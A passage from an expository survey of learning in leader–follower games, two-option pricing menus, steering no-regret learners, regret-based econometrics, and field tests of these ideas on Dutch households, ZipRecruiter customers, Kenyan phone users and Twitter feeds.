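So far the leader has learned about one set of preferences at a time. If he meets a randomly drawn type of follower each round, his records mix the choices of different types, which can hide what each type's choices would reveal alone.

In the small game from earlier, the follower chooses the third action, C, only when the leader plays U between 49.9% and 50.1% of the time. Suppose half the followers have her payoffs and the other half have the payoffs of A and B exchanged. Outside that narrow interval, the leader always sees A half the time and B half the time. If he knew each follower's type, he could find the interval by repeated halving, because each type plays A on one side of it and B on the other. If he sees only the actions, he can't tell whether to play U more or less often, so he can find the interval only by chance.

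*Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* proves that regret can be very large in this setting. If the followers' payoffs are fractions that take up to L binary digits to write down, some games with only a few actions and types force any learner's regret to the order of 2^(2L), which is about 10¹⁹ when L is 32.

If the leader also sees the follower's type after each round, his regret can be kept to order √T, provided that the number of actions he can choose from is fixed. At each stage, the paper's algorithm estimates how common each type is and learns the best-response regions of the more common types. It can skip the rarest types because they add little to his regret. It then discards strategies that are clearly worse than the best, halves the permitted loss, and repeats.

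A leader who already knows the payoffs of every possible type can learn enough from actions alone. In the example, he would know where the interval was and that both types play C inside it. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* studies this case, where he has to learn only how common each type is. His regret grows like √T whether he sees types or actions, but the factors multiplying √T differ. With one follower, ten types, ten leader actions and a million rounds, the bounds are about 3,200 with types and 10,000 with actions, ignoring constants and logarithms. With five followers in each round, the bound for types stays the same, but the bound for actions exceeds the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing.

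### Two options instead of one price

A seller who posts one price learns only whether a customer's value is above or below it. He can sort customers into three groups by offering two versions of the item at once. Zuo's seller used such menus mainly to avoid losing sales to a patient buyer with a fixed value. *The Power of Two Choices in Dynamic Pricing* (Dai, Lin and Slivkins, 2026) uses them to learn about a stream of myopic customers whose values vary at random.

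Suppose the seller offers half of the item for 0.20 or the whole item for 0.50. A customer with value v gains v/2 − 0.20 from the half and v − 0.50 from the whole. The half is worth buying if v is at least 0.40, and the whole is better than the half if v is above 0.60.

| Customer's value | Offered a price of 0.40 | Offered a price of 0.60 | Offered the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Refuses | Refuses | Buys nothing |
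| 0.50 | Buys | Refuses | Buys half |
| 0.70 | Buys | Buys | Buys the whole |

The menu provides the extra information while bringing in the same average revenue from every customer as a coin toss between prices of 0.40 and 0.60. Dai and colleagues show that any random choice among a list of prices has an equivalent menu with one option per price.

The gain is largest when the seller wants to count customers in a narrow range. Suppose about half of all customers would pay 0.50, and 1% have values between 0.50 and 0.51. The seller wants to estimate that 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. With single prices, he has to estimate the share who buy at 0.50 and the share who buy at 0.51, then subtract. At each price about half of customers buy, so both estimates are noisy and he needs about a million customers. With a menu, he can count the customers in the range directly. Few customers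 fall in it, so the count varies little and about 10,000 customers are enough.

The seller then needs on the order of 1/ε² customers to find a price within ε of the best average revenue, instead of the 1/ε³ he needs with single prices, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 customers instead of a million.

Dai and colleagues prove that with two options, regret over T customers grows like √T, compared with T^⅔ for single prices. For a million customers, √T is 1,000 and T^⅔ is 10,000, but these figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The proved bound for two options includes a factor of log⁴ T, which is about 36,000 for a million customers.

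They also prove that longer menus cannot improve on the √T rate. Even if a seller offered infinitely many options and could infer each customer's exact value from her choice, his regret would still grow like √T in the worst case. A second option is therefore enough to get the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors. It is useful only for what the seller learns from it, since a seller who knew how customers' values were distributed could do no better than to post a single price, according to a 1981 result by the economist Roger Myerson.

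The method depends on customers noticing tiny differences. To keep his revenue up while he learns, the seller offers a menu that is almost the same as selling at his best current price. He might offer 99.9% of the item for 0.4995 or all of it for 0.50001. A customer with a value of 0.505 should take the smaller version, but she gains only 0.000005 more from it than from the whole item. Dai and colleagues make the difference between the options even smaller when there are many customers. If customers choose by quantal response, those who buy will divide almost equally between the two versions, and the seller will learn almost nothing from which one they take.

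## 2023–2026: followers who are still learning their own best response

A follower who makes random mistakes still has a rough idea of what each action is worth to her, but a commuter new to a city or an advertiser entering a new auction does not. These followers have to learn this from experience, so the leader has to learn from choices they make while they are still learning.

Game theorists usually describe such a follower by how well she does over time. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, call her a no-regret learner if no single action, played throughout, would have served her much better, meaning that her ordinary regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Many algorithms that achieve this are also mean-based. The follower tracks the total payoff each action would have earned her so far, and she rarely picks an action whose total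 is far behind another's. With multiplicative weights, a common example, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its total. This is the quantal response formula with past totals in place of current payoffs.

### How the past carries over

This example adds a safe action, S, for the follower to the small game from 2009. S gives her a payoff of 2/3 whatever the leader does. Each cell lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

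| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B | Follower plays S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | 2, 1 | 4, 0 | 6, 2/3 |
| Leader plays D | 1, 0 | 3, 1 | 0, 2/3 |

Suppose the follower always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, a mean-based rule known as fictitious play. The leader plays D for 100 rounds and then U for 200.

| Rounds | Leader plays | Follower plays | Her payoff per round | His payoff per round |
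|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | D | B | 1 | 3 |
| 101–150 | U | B | 0 | 4 |
| 151–300 | U | S | 2/3 | 6 |

After 100 rounds, B has a total of 100 and A has a total of 0. S catches up with B at round 150, and A catches up with S only at round 300. The leader therefore plays U 200 times without seeing A, the follower's best response to U.

She ends with no regret, because she has earned 200, the same as if she had always played A or always played S. The leader has averaged 4.67 a round. Against a follower who always best-responded, he could have averaged at most 4, by playing U two thirds of the time. Deng and colleagues show that a leader who knows the game can secure roughly this Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, under mild assumptions, and can sometimes get more from a mean-based one.

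A no-swap-regret learner meets a stricter standard. For each action she used, no other action would have done much better in the rounds when she used it. The follower above fails this standard because A would have earned her 150 in the rounds when she played S, and S earned her only 100. The leader cannot average noticeably more than his Stackelberg value against a follower who meets it.

### Why some learners take exponentially long to reveal their responses

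A leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs needs to see the follower's best responses to many different strategies. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) have the leader repeat each strategy until it dominates the history the follower is responding to. If the follower's algorithm keeps regret low over every stretch of rounds, not only over the whole game, as online gradient descent does, the number of rounds needed is polynomial in the number of responses the leader wants to see. Against other no-regret learners, the leader may have to outweigh the follower's entire history each time, and the number of rounds can grow exponentially.

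Brown and colleagues prove that this growth is sometimes unavoidable. In their game, the leader has M actions. For each one, the follower has a response that gives her a utility of 1, but the leader cannot tell in advance whether that response will benefit him or give him nothing. For every pair of his actions, she also has a safe action, like S, that gives her a utility of 2/3 against either.

A mean-based follower will play her best response to an action only if the leader has played that action about twice as often as any other. If he plays the first action once, he must play the second twice, the third four times, and so on, which takes about a million rounds for 20 actions. The proof uses a growth factor of 3/2 instead of 2 because it is for a variant of multiplicative weights, which follows the totals only approximately.

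The leader can learn the Stackelberg strategy of the same game from a no-swap-regret follower in a polynomial number of rounds. Each round in which she plays S while he plays U adds 1/3 to what she would have gained by replacing S with A. Only earlier rounds in which she played S and earned more than A would have given her can offset this, and there are few of them, so she must soon switch to A. The number of rounds needed to learn a follower's preferences therefore depends on how she learns, even if her utility function stays the same.

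Brown and colleagues' general method assumes that the follower's regret is low at every point in the game and that no best-response region is tiny. According to *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025), a leader who knows only that the follower is a no-regret learner cannot always learn to steer the follower to the Stackelberg outcome, but can do so under further assumptions about the follower's algorithm. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies a leader who uses advice about that algorithm to find a good strategy with less computation.

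Payments offer another way around the barrier. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) considers a mediator who can pay players for taking particular actions. The mediator narrows down the differences between a player's utilities by a kind of repeated halving. For a single player with ten actions and an accuracy of 0.1, this takes on the order of 1,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The method assumes that players keep a separate memory for each context the mediator announces, so that a new context starts with no history. This removes the carry-over that makes mean-based learners slow, but people may not be able to set aside their earlier experience whenever a new context is announced.

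### When both sides are uncertain

So far the follower has applied a fixed learning rule while the leader planned around it. Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Is Knowledge Power?*, let both sides plan. A game is drawn at random from a list, and two players then play it many times. Both know the list and the probability of each game. Before play, each receives a private hint that names the true game with probability p and otherwise names a game redrawn with the same probabilities. With two equally likely games and p = 0.9, the hint is right 95% of the time.

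Both players know how reliable the two hints are, but neither sees the other's hint. During play, each sees the other's strategies but only their own payoffs. Each player chooses an algorithm in advance. The paper looks for equilibria, which are pairs of algorithms where neither player could gain in the long run by switching.

If neither hint is fully reliable, then for either player there are lists of games for which no equilibrium gives that player their average Stackelberg value, however long the game lasts. This can happen even to the player with the better hint, because the other player may discover the game sooner. In one example, a player's payoff from a certain action is between 1 and 2 in one game and between 3 and 7 in the other, whatever her opponent does, so she can identify the game by trying that action once. Her opponent's payoffs are the same in both games, so he learns nothing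 from them.

An opponent in this position can learn the game only from her behaviour, and she may do better by acting as though the other game were being played, like the followers who mislead on purpose. Even if her behaviour eventually reveals the game, he may be unable to benefit, because an algorithm that exploited the information would give her a reason to behave differently. If he learned the game from an outside source, some equilibrium would give him his Stackelberg value. Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues argue that earlier positive results, including Roth, Ullman and Wu's, depend on a follower who does not plan ahead.

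### Settling for a local optimum

Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang return to a mean-based follower but give the leader a less ambitious goal: a local Stackelberg strategy, one that no nearby strategy noticeably improves on. In the game with S, suppose he plays U with probability q and she best-responds. His payoff is 3 + q for q up to 1/3, then 6q up to 2/3, and 1 + q beyond that, with local peaks of 3.33, 4 and 2 at q = 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Depending on where he starts, he could end up with a payoff of 2, half the maximum. In security games, however, a local Stackelberg strategy is as good for the defender as the global one.

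The follower responds to the leader's average past play, so the leader searches by moving that average in small steps. If he has played U in 50 of 100 rounds, playing it once more raises its share to 50.5%. He shifts the average in whichever direction would increase his payoff if her response stayed the same. When her response changes, he has crossed into another best-response region. He then moves back, locates the boundary by repeated halving, and continues to improve within the original region.

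Once he can gain no more there, he looks for neighbouring regions by shifting the average slightly in random directions and watching for new responses. With many actions, a neighbouring region may be so thin that random shifts would almost never reach it. So each time he finds a region, he restricts the search to the boundaries he has already found, where undiscovered regions take up a larger share of the space. If a neighbouring region offers him more, he moves into it and repeats the process.

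The number of rounds the leader needs is polynomial in the numbers of actions if the regions are not too small and their boundaries are not too nearly aligned. The condition on boundaries holds with high probability if the follower's payoffs contain some random noise. But the number of rounds grows exponentially as the permitted error ε shrinks, and Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang prove that this is unavoidable against fictitious play. The leader can move his average by only about 1/t in round t, so it can travel only about ln T in total over T rounds. In their hardest games, he has to follow a winding path through about 1/ε small regions, each a little better for him than the last. A path of length 10 takes about 22,000 rounds, and one of length 20 takes about 485 million.

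### Planning when the payoffs are known

A leader who knows the follower's payoffs and exact learning rule may still be unable to compute his best plan. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved that unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can always achieve a payoff within a certain fixed amount per round of that from the best sequence of actions. This holds for a broad class of mean-based learners, even if the leader may randomise. An earlier result by Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) covered only multiplicative weights and leaders who do not randomise.

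The proof uses games in which the leader first spends unprofitable rounds raising the follower's total for a response he wants. He can then collect a payoff each time she plays it, until its total has fallen too low. But raising the totals of two conflicting responses also raises the total of an alarm action that gives him no payoff, and she plays that instead. To plan well, he has to find a large set of responses in which no two conflict. This is the independent set problem, which is NP-hard even to approximate.

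In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the leader can plan easily by playing his best response to the follower's current probabilities each round. This earns him at least the value of the game, which is the most he could guarantee against any opponent. Because the follower has low regret, no other plan can average much more than this value.

Planning is hard for a different reason than learning unknown payoffs. A leader who knows the payoffs can compute his Stackelberg strategy in polynomial time by linear programming and settle for that, but the best long-run plan is too hard to compute. In Brown and colleagues' game, the leader could also compute the Stackelberg strategy easily if he knew the payoffs, but he lacks the observations needed to learn them, and more computing power would not supply those observations.

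### What a learner's choices reveal

When a follower is still learning, her choices reflect her experience as well as her utility. Suppose the buyer who values x units at √x buys the fixed quantity that would have served her best so far, which is the best quantity for the average price she has faced. After 30 days at a price of 1 and 10 days at a price of 2, the average is 1.25, so she buys 0.16 units. If the seller applies the price rule to this purchase at the current price of 2, he concludes that her marginal value at 0.16 units is 2, when it is 1.25. He could correct the mistake if he knew how she learns.

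Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, infer bidders' values without knowing how they learn, by assuming only that their regret is low. Suppose an advertiser has won 50% of a long series of auctions and paid an average of 20 pence per auction, counting those she lost. An analyst who knows the rules and everyone's bids can calculate what other fixed bids would have brought her. A higher bid would have won 70% of the auctions at an average cost of 32 pence, and a lower one 30% at 10 pence. If a win is worth v pence to her and her average regret is at most r pence, then

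0.2v − 12 ≤ r and 10 − 0.2v ≤ r.

If the bidder has no regret, her value is between 50 and 60 pence. If she has a regret of up to 2 pence per auction, it could be between 40 and 70 pence. Comparisons with more bids may narrow the range. An analyst who could assume that bidders were in equilibrium could pinpoint their values, but *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) notes that low regret alone isn't enough to do so.

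The analyst usually does not know r either, and can only find the set of all pairs of value and regret that fit the bids, which Nekipelov and colleagues call the rationalizable set. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes this set by linear inequalities like the two above. To get a single estimate, *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) picks the value that implies the least regret. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) instead averages all possible values, with weights that fall exponentially as regret rises.

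The uncertainty about a bidder's value can be lopsided. In the 2016 experiment, bidders with low values mostly won the worst advertising positions. Their bids would have implied little regret if their values had been even lower, but more regret if their values had been higher. The bids therefore put a firmer upper limit than lower limit on these bidders' values. The opposite was true for bidders with high values.

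## 2014–2026: tests on real shoppers, applicants and users

Most of the methods so far assume that people choose consistently, or that their mistakes follow a known pattern. Many also use people's choices to measure what is good for them. Since 2014, researchers have tested some of these assumptions on Dutch households, American employers, Kenyan smartphone owners and users of a social network.

### How consistent people are

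In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues asked 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands to divide a budget between two accounts 25 times. The computer drew a new budget and new prices each time. At the end, it picked one round at random and one of the two accounts with equal probability, then paid a quarter of a euro for each point in that account. Participants who put everything into the cheaper account earned the most on average but risked getting nothing.

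A test of GARP, the consistency condition behind Afriat's theorem, shows only whether a person's choices violate it. To measure how serious the violations are, Choi and colleagues used an index that Afriat proposed in 1972. For a given share e, a chosen bundle counts as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost no more than e times what the person spent. Lowering e removes comparisons, and the index is the highest e at which no violation remains.

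For example, a shopper might buy one coffee and two teas for 5 on Monday, when two coffees and one tea cost 4. On Tuesday she buys two coffees and one tea for 5, when one coffee and two teas cost 4. Her index is 4/5, or 0.8, which means her choices fit a utility function only if she is allowed to waste up to a fifth of her money.

The Dutch participants had an average index of 0.881, so their budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average before the violations disappeared. In an earlier laboratory experiment, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they made 50 choices each and so had more chances to contradict themselves. Within the Dutch sample, the reduction was 5.1 percentage points larger for older participants than for younger ones, and 3.3 points larger for people with low incomes than for those with high incomes.

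Errors of this size would be a problem for Roth, Ullman and Wu's method. In the running example, the buyer spends 0.125 per round at the seller's best price. If she ignored gains worth up to 12% of that, the method could not guarantee accuracy better than about 0.7 units, and the seller wants to sell only a sixteenth of a unit. The comparison is rough because the index reflects a person's worst contradictions rather than her typical error.

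Choi and colleagues also compared the index with household wealth in a sample of 517 households, using the index of the person who managed the money. Households where that person's index was one standard deviation higher had about 18% more wealth, after allowing for income, education and other characteristics. Adding further controls changed the link little, but the experiment did not vary anyone's consistency, so it cannot show that consistency makes people richer.

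Someone can score high on the index and still choose badly. A participant who always puts every point into the first account scores a perfect 1, although she often buys the more expensive account when both are equally likely to pay. Because the odds were equal, swapping the accounts' labels should not matter. Choi and colleagues therefore added a mirror image of every choice to each participant's record and recalculated the index, and the average fell to 0.733.

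The index also can't be used to tell whether a violation came from a slip, a rule of thumb or a change of mind. It doesn't test the stronger assumptions a seller needs, such as quasi-linear utility, which Castillo and Freer tested in their more recent census-typing experiment. Their results are hard to compare with the Dutch ones because they used an exact test of consistency, which even someone with an index of 0.99 fails. Stango and Zinman (2020), in *We Are All Behavioral, More or Less*, used the Dutch experiment's interface to measure consistency as part of a broader classification of how consumers make decisions.

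### Prices that a company really charged

ZipRecruiter, an American recruitment website, charged small employers 99 dollars a month in 2015. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) reports two experiments in which the company varied this price. In the first, 7,867 prospective customers each saw one of ten prices, chosen at random. The table shows five of these prices, and its last column multiplies each price by the share of customers who subscribed at that price.

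| Monthly price | Share who subscribed | Revenue per prospective customer |
|---|---|---|
| $19 | 36% | $7 |
| $99 | 24% | $24 |
| $199 | 18% | $36 |
| $249 | 17% | $42 |
| $399 | 11% | $44 |

Serving another customer cost the company almost nothing, so revenue was nearly the same as profit. Raising the price from $99 to $199 lost only a quarter of the subscribers. However, even with nearly 8,000 customers, the results could not show whether the best price was $249, $399 or higher.

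Dubé and Misra estimated the best price with a model of demand that applied the quantal response formula to two options, subscribing or not. They let the value each employer placed on subscribing, and its sensitivity to price, depend on the answers it gave at registration, such as its state and the benefits it offered. According to the model, the best single price was $327, and the best personal prices ranged from $126 to $6,292.

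The company did not charge all of these prices. Its managers chose to test a single price of $249, because similar prices were common in the industry, and capped personal prices at $499. In the second experiment, about 5,300 new small employers each saw the old price, the new single price or a personal price.

| Pricing plan | Predicted revenue per prospective customer | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|
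| $99 for everyone | $25.50 | $22.57 |
| $249 for everyone | $38.37 | $37.79 |
| Personal prices up to $499 | $41.05 | $41.59 |
| $327 for everyone | $39.01 | Never charged |
| Personal prices without a limit | $46.57 | Never charged |

The last two predictions are for the customers in the first experiment. The model predicted revenue well for the plans that the company tried. The company did not try personal prices without a limit, so there is only a prediction for them, and about a quarter of those prices were higher than any price in the first experiment.

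Most of the actual gain came from raising the single price. Personal prices brought in 10% more than charging everyone 249 dollars, but the evidence for that difference was weaker (p = 0.069). ZipRecruiter raised its standard price to 249 dollars shortly after the first experiment and kept it there until at least May 2021.

The employers had little reason to mislead the company. Most would not have known that their answers affected the price, and false answers would have made the site worse at matching them with applicants. But Dubé and Misra could not check the answers, and they accept that employers might learn to game the system.

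### Ruling out prices without trying them

A company that tries ten prices equally often shows many customers prices that turn out to be bad. In *Dynamic Online Pricing with Incomplete Information Using Multiarmed Bandit Experiments*, Misra, Schwartz and Abernethy (2019) use revealed preference to reduce the number of customers who see such prices. Someone who refuses a product at 2 pounds would also refuse it at 3 pounds, so a seller can learn about a price without ever charging it.

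Suppose 70% of customers buy at 1 pound and 20% buy at 2 pounds. At most 20% would buy at 3 pounds, so that price could bring in at most 60 pence per customer. The seller already makes 70 pence per customer at 1 pound, so he can rule out 3 pounds without trying it. With real data, he sees only a sample of customers at each price, so he has to allow for chance. The method applies this reasoning to groups of similar customers and combines it with an algorithm that tries promising prices more often.

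Misra and colleagues proved that the method does as well as possible in the long run whenever demand does not rise with price. They also simulated it with data from an existing field experiment, so no customer saw a price it had chosen. Simulated profits rose by 43% during the month of testing, which amounts to about 4% over a year.

*Nonparametric Pricing Bandits Leveraging Informational Externalities to Learn the Demand Curve* adds the assumption that demand is similar at nearby prices, so the seller can use a sale at one price to learn about demand at prices close to it. Its results also come from simulations.

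The deals website Groupon used a learning method on its customers. *Dynamic Pricing and Demand Learning with Limited Price Experimentation* considers a seller who can change his price only a few times and knows that the true demand curve is one of a short list. With m changes allowed, his regret over T periods grows like the logarithm applied m times to T. For a million periods and two changes, that is only about 2.6, ignoring constants. Regret grows this slowly largely because the seller only has to find out which curve on the list is correct. The field study at Groupon found significant effects on revenue and bookings.

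No one appears to have tested the method of Roth, Ullman and Wu on real buyers. ZipRecruiter sold a single subscription and fixed its test prices in advance, so it wasn't steering customers towards a target bundle. The Dutch participants divided budgets between two goods many times, but the computer drew their prices at random. A direct test would have to adjust several prices after each purchase and check whether the purchases approached a target. Even a laboratory test with two goods would show whether ordinary inconsistency in people's choices stops LearnPrice from working.

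### Phone users who knew the rule

Lenders in Kenya use data from applicants' phones to decide how much to lend them, and some borrowers have learned which habits raise their limits. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, built an app that imitated these lenders. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app paid weekly rewards instead. The average payment was similar to a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, about 5 dollars.

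*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an early version of the study, reports an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. An app first recorded how they used their phones when no rewards were offered. In other weeks, it offered each person a reward for a randomly chosen habit, such as 3 shillings for every text sent. People sent about 25 more texts a week for each US cent offered per text, but called only 0.5 more people during working hours for each cent offered per person called.

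Björkegren and colleagues used these responses to estimate what it costs people to change each habit. In their model, changing a habit by w costs cw²/2. If the rule pays β for each unit, the person gains βw − cw²/2, which is highest at

w = β/c.

People therefore change a habit more when it carries more weight in the rule and is easier to change. A standard rule gives each habit the weight that predicts best in weeks without rewards. The researchers' robust rule instead minimises the errors the model predicts after people have changed their habits, so it relies less on habits like texting.

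In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use led it to classify them as, for example, high-income. Some participants received no further information, while others saw the exact formula and a calculator that showed how much they would earn if they made more calls or sent fewer texts. Showing participants the formula made the standard rule perform 23% worse, but the robust rule only 9.3% worse. The standard errors were about 6 and 4 percentage points, respectively.

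The experiment supports the idea behind strategic classification, that a designer can predict how people will adapt and allow for it. But phone use was a poor guide to some of the characteristics the app was meant to predict. In the 2020 version, a standard regression on twelve phone habits explained only about 2% of the variation in income, so even a rule that nobody gamed would have made many mistakes.

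Björkegren and colleagues also measured how hard each behaviour was to change before they put the final rules into effect, whereas Dong and colleagues' bank learns while using its rule, so the experiment doesn't show how well such a bank would do. It also doesn't show what happens when people know that their responses will shape later rules. A borrower who knew this could pretend that texting was hard for her, so that the lender would rely on texts and she could later send more of them.

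### Choices that people regret

People can respond predictably to incentives and still make choices they later regret. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a social media user with two sets of preferences. Her impulses can keep her scrolling, while her considered preferences determine whether the time was worth it and whether she opens the app at all.

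Suppose the first ten posts in a feed are worth 3 pence each to a user, and the rest are worth nothing. Each post takes time that she values at 1 penny. If she stops after ten posts, she gains 20 pence. If the later posts tempt her to keep reading until the 25th, she gains only 5 pence.

A platform that counts posts would conclude that the second feed was better, because she read 25 posts instead of ten. But it would see the same count from a user who found all 25 posts worth 3 pence each and gained 50 pence, so it cannot tell from the count which kind of user it has.

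The platform can learn something from whether she comes back. If an even more tempting feed kept her reading for 35 posts, she would lose 5 pence per visit and, based on her considered preferences, would delete the app. Changes that lengthen each visit can therefore eventually reduce total use. A platform that measures only single visits would not notice this until she had left.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter users' choices with their stated preferences. In February 2023, they collected about twenty posts for each of about 800 users. Twitter's algorithm had selected about half of these posts, largely by predicted clicks, replies and likes, and the rest were the newest posts from accounts the user followed. The researchers then asked each user about each post, including whether she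 wanted to see posts like it.

Among the political posts, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest posts, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users said they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its selection of posts about politics, the subject where anger attracts the most attention.

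The researchers also ranked the same posts by what users said they wanted to see. The resulting feed contained less anger and hostility, but it also tended to contain fewer posts from the other political side. The study covers one platform over a few weeks. Users never used the alternative feed day to day, so the study can't show whether they would have been happier with it or kept using it.

### Why surveys don't settle the matter

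People's choices may also differ from what they say they want because what they say is wrong. A user may tell a researcher that she wants serious news because she thinks she ought to, and then enjoy the gossip she clicks on. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that people also tend to overstate what they would pay.

People also adjust their survey answers when something depends on what they say. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in Indonesia, where a census added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16%, apparently to look poorer. A designer who replaces choices with survey answers therefore still faces strategic behaviour.

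Measuring costs by experiment is expensive, so in their Kenyan study Björkegren and colleagues also asked people hypothetical questions about how they would change their phone use for a reward. An online appendix of August 2026 compares the two kinds of data. Among seven habits used in their rules, the experiment found that the hardest was about 100 times as costly to change as the easiest. In the survey answers, the largest difference was only about 1.5 times.

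The survey answers were still of some use. The researchers used their experimental estimates to predict how rules based on each kind of data would perform once people knew the formula. For guessing income, the standard rule's typical error in the size of the reward was $3.88. A robust rule reduced this to $3.64 when based on the survey answers and $3.59 when based on the experiment, so the survey achieved about four fifths of the experiment's improvement. For guessing intelligence, the experiment's estimates reduced the error only slightly, and the survey answers did not reduce it at all.
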